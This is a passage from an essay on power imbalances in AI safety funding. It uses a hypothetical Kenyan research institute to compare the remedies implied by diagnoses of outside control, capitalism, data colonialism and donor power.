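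**Exclusion of local knowledge.** Suppose the institute's staff know that criminals in Nairobi are using chatbots to write mobile-money scams in Sheng, the city's mixed slang, and ask to spend part of the grant on testing for this. The claim is true if the foundation's reviewers reject the idea because they have never heard of it, and nobody who understands Sheng can challenge them. The exclusion would be especially clear if they accepted a similar proposal from Stanford. But if the reviewers study the evidence, give reasons and still prefer the work on biological weapons, they have disagreed with the institute without excluding what it knows.

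The donors' longtermism is not enough to show that a doctrine justifies all this, because a person can care about the far future and still treat the institute well. The claim would be true if, say, foundation staff argued in a memo that Kenyan objections could be set aside because trillions of future lives were at stake. It would be false if the foundation justified the grant by its benefits to people now alive, including Kenyans, and changed its plans when Kenyans objected. Most foundations would never write such a memo, so a critic would have to look for a pattern in whose objections they overrule.

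### What each diagnosis recommends

People who agree about the facts of a case can still want different remedies. Someone who sees outside control as the main problem will usually want national control of technology. Kenya could fund the institute itself, keep government data on computers in the country, or buy computing power jointly with its neighbours. These steps would strengthen its bargaining position, as Slobodian hopes, but would not make it independent. Even China, which built almost everything else, still lacks the most advanced AI chips.

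A critic who thinks the trouble is capitalism will look first to workers. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, mostly in Venezuela, and uses "platform extractivism" to describe an industry that depends on inequality within societies as well as on differences of power between countries. Slobodian similarly points to workers who find each other online and devise ways to cope with the platforms that employ them, to engineers at Google and Meta who opposed military contracts, and to worker-owned platforms. If the invented institute hired people to read abusive text, they could organise for better pay and counselling, and it would make no difference that their employer was Kenyan. But a union would have little influence over which dangers the foundation pays to study.

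Data colonialism, as Couldry and Mejias describe it, happens in both rich and poor countries, so it calls for rules in both. They have argued for a new legal and regulatory order to make it "liveable", and by 2021 they were saying that real solutions would require "profound societal change". Most useful regulation does not depend on whether colonialism is the right word. A law that makes companies pay for the books they train on would work equally well whether legislators saw the copying as colonialism or theft.

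If the problem is the **power of donors over recipients**, the remedy is to change the terms of grants. The invented foundation could promise a year's funding after any dispute, let the institute publish without permission, and let reviewers in Nairobi approve work that the foundation's own staff would have rejected. The promise of a year's funding might cost it $1 million for research it no longer believed in. The foundation could put all these terms into its next contract without a new law, but they would not raise a labeller's wages at Sama or give Kenya more computing power.
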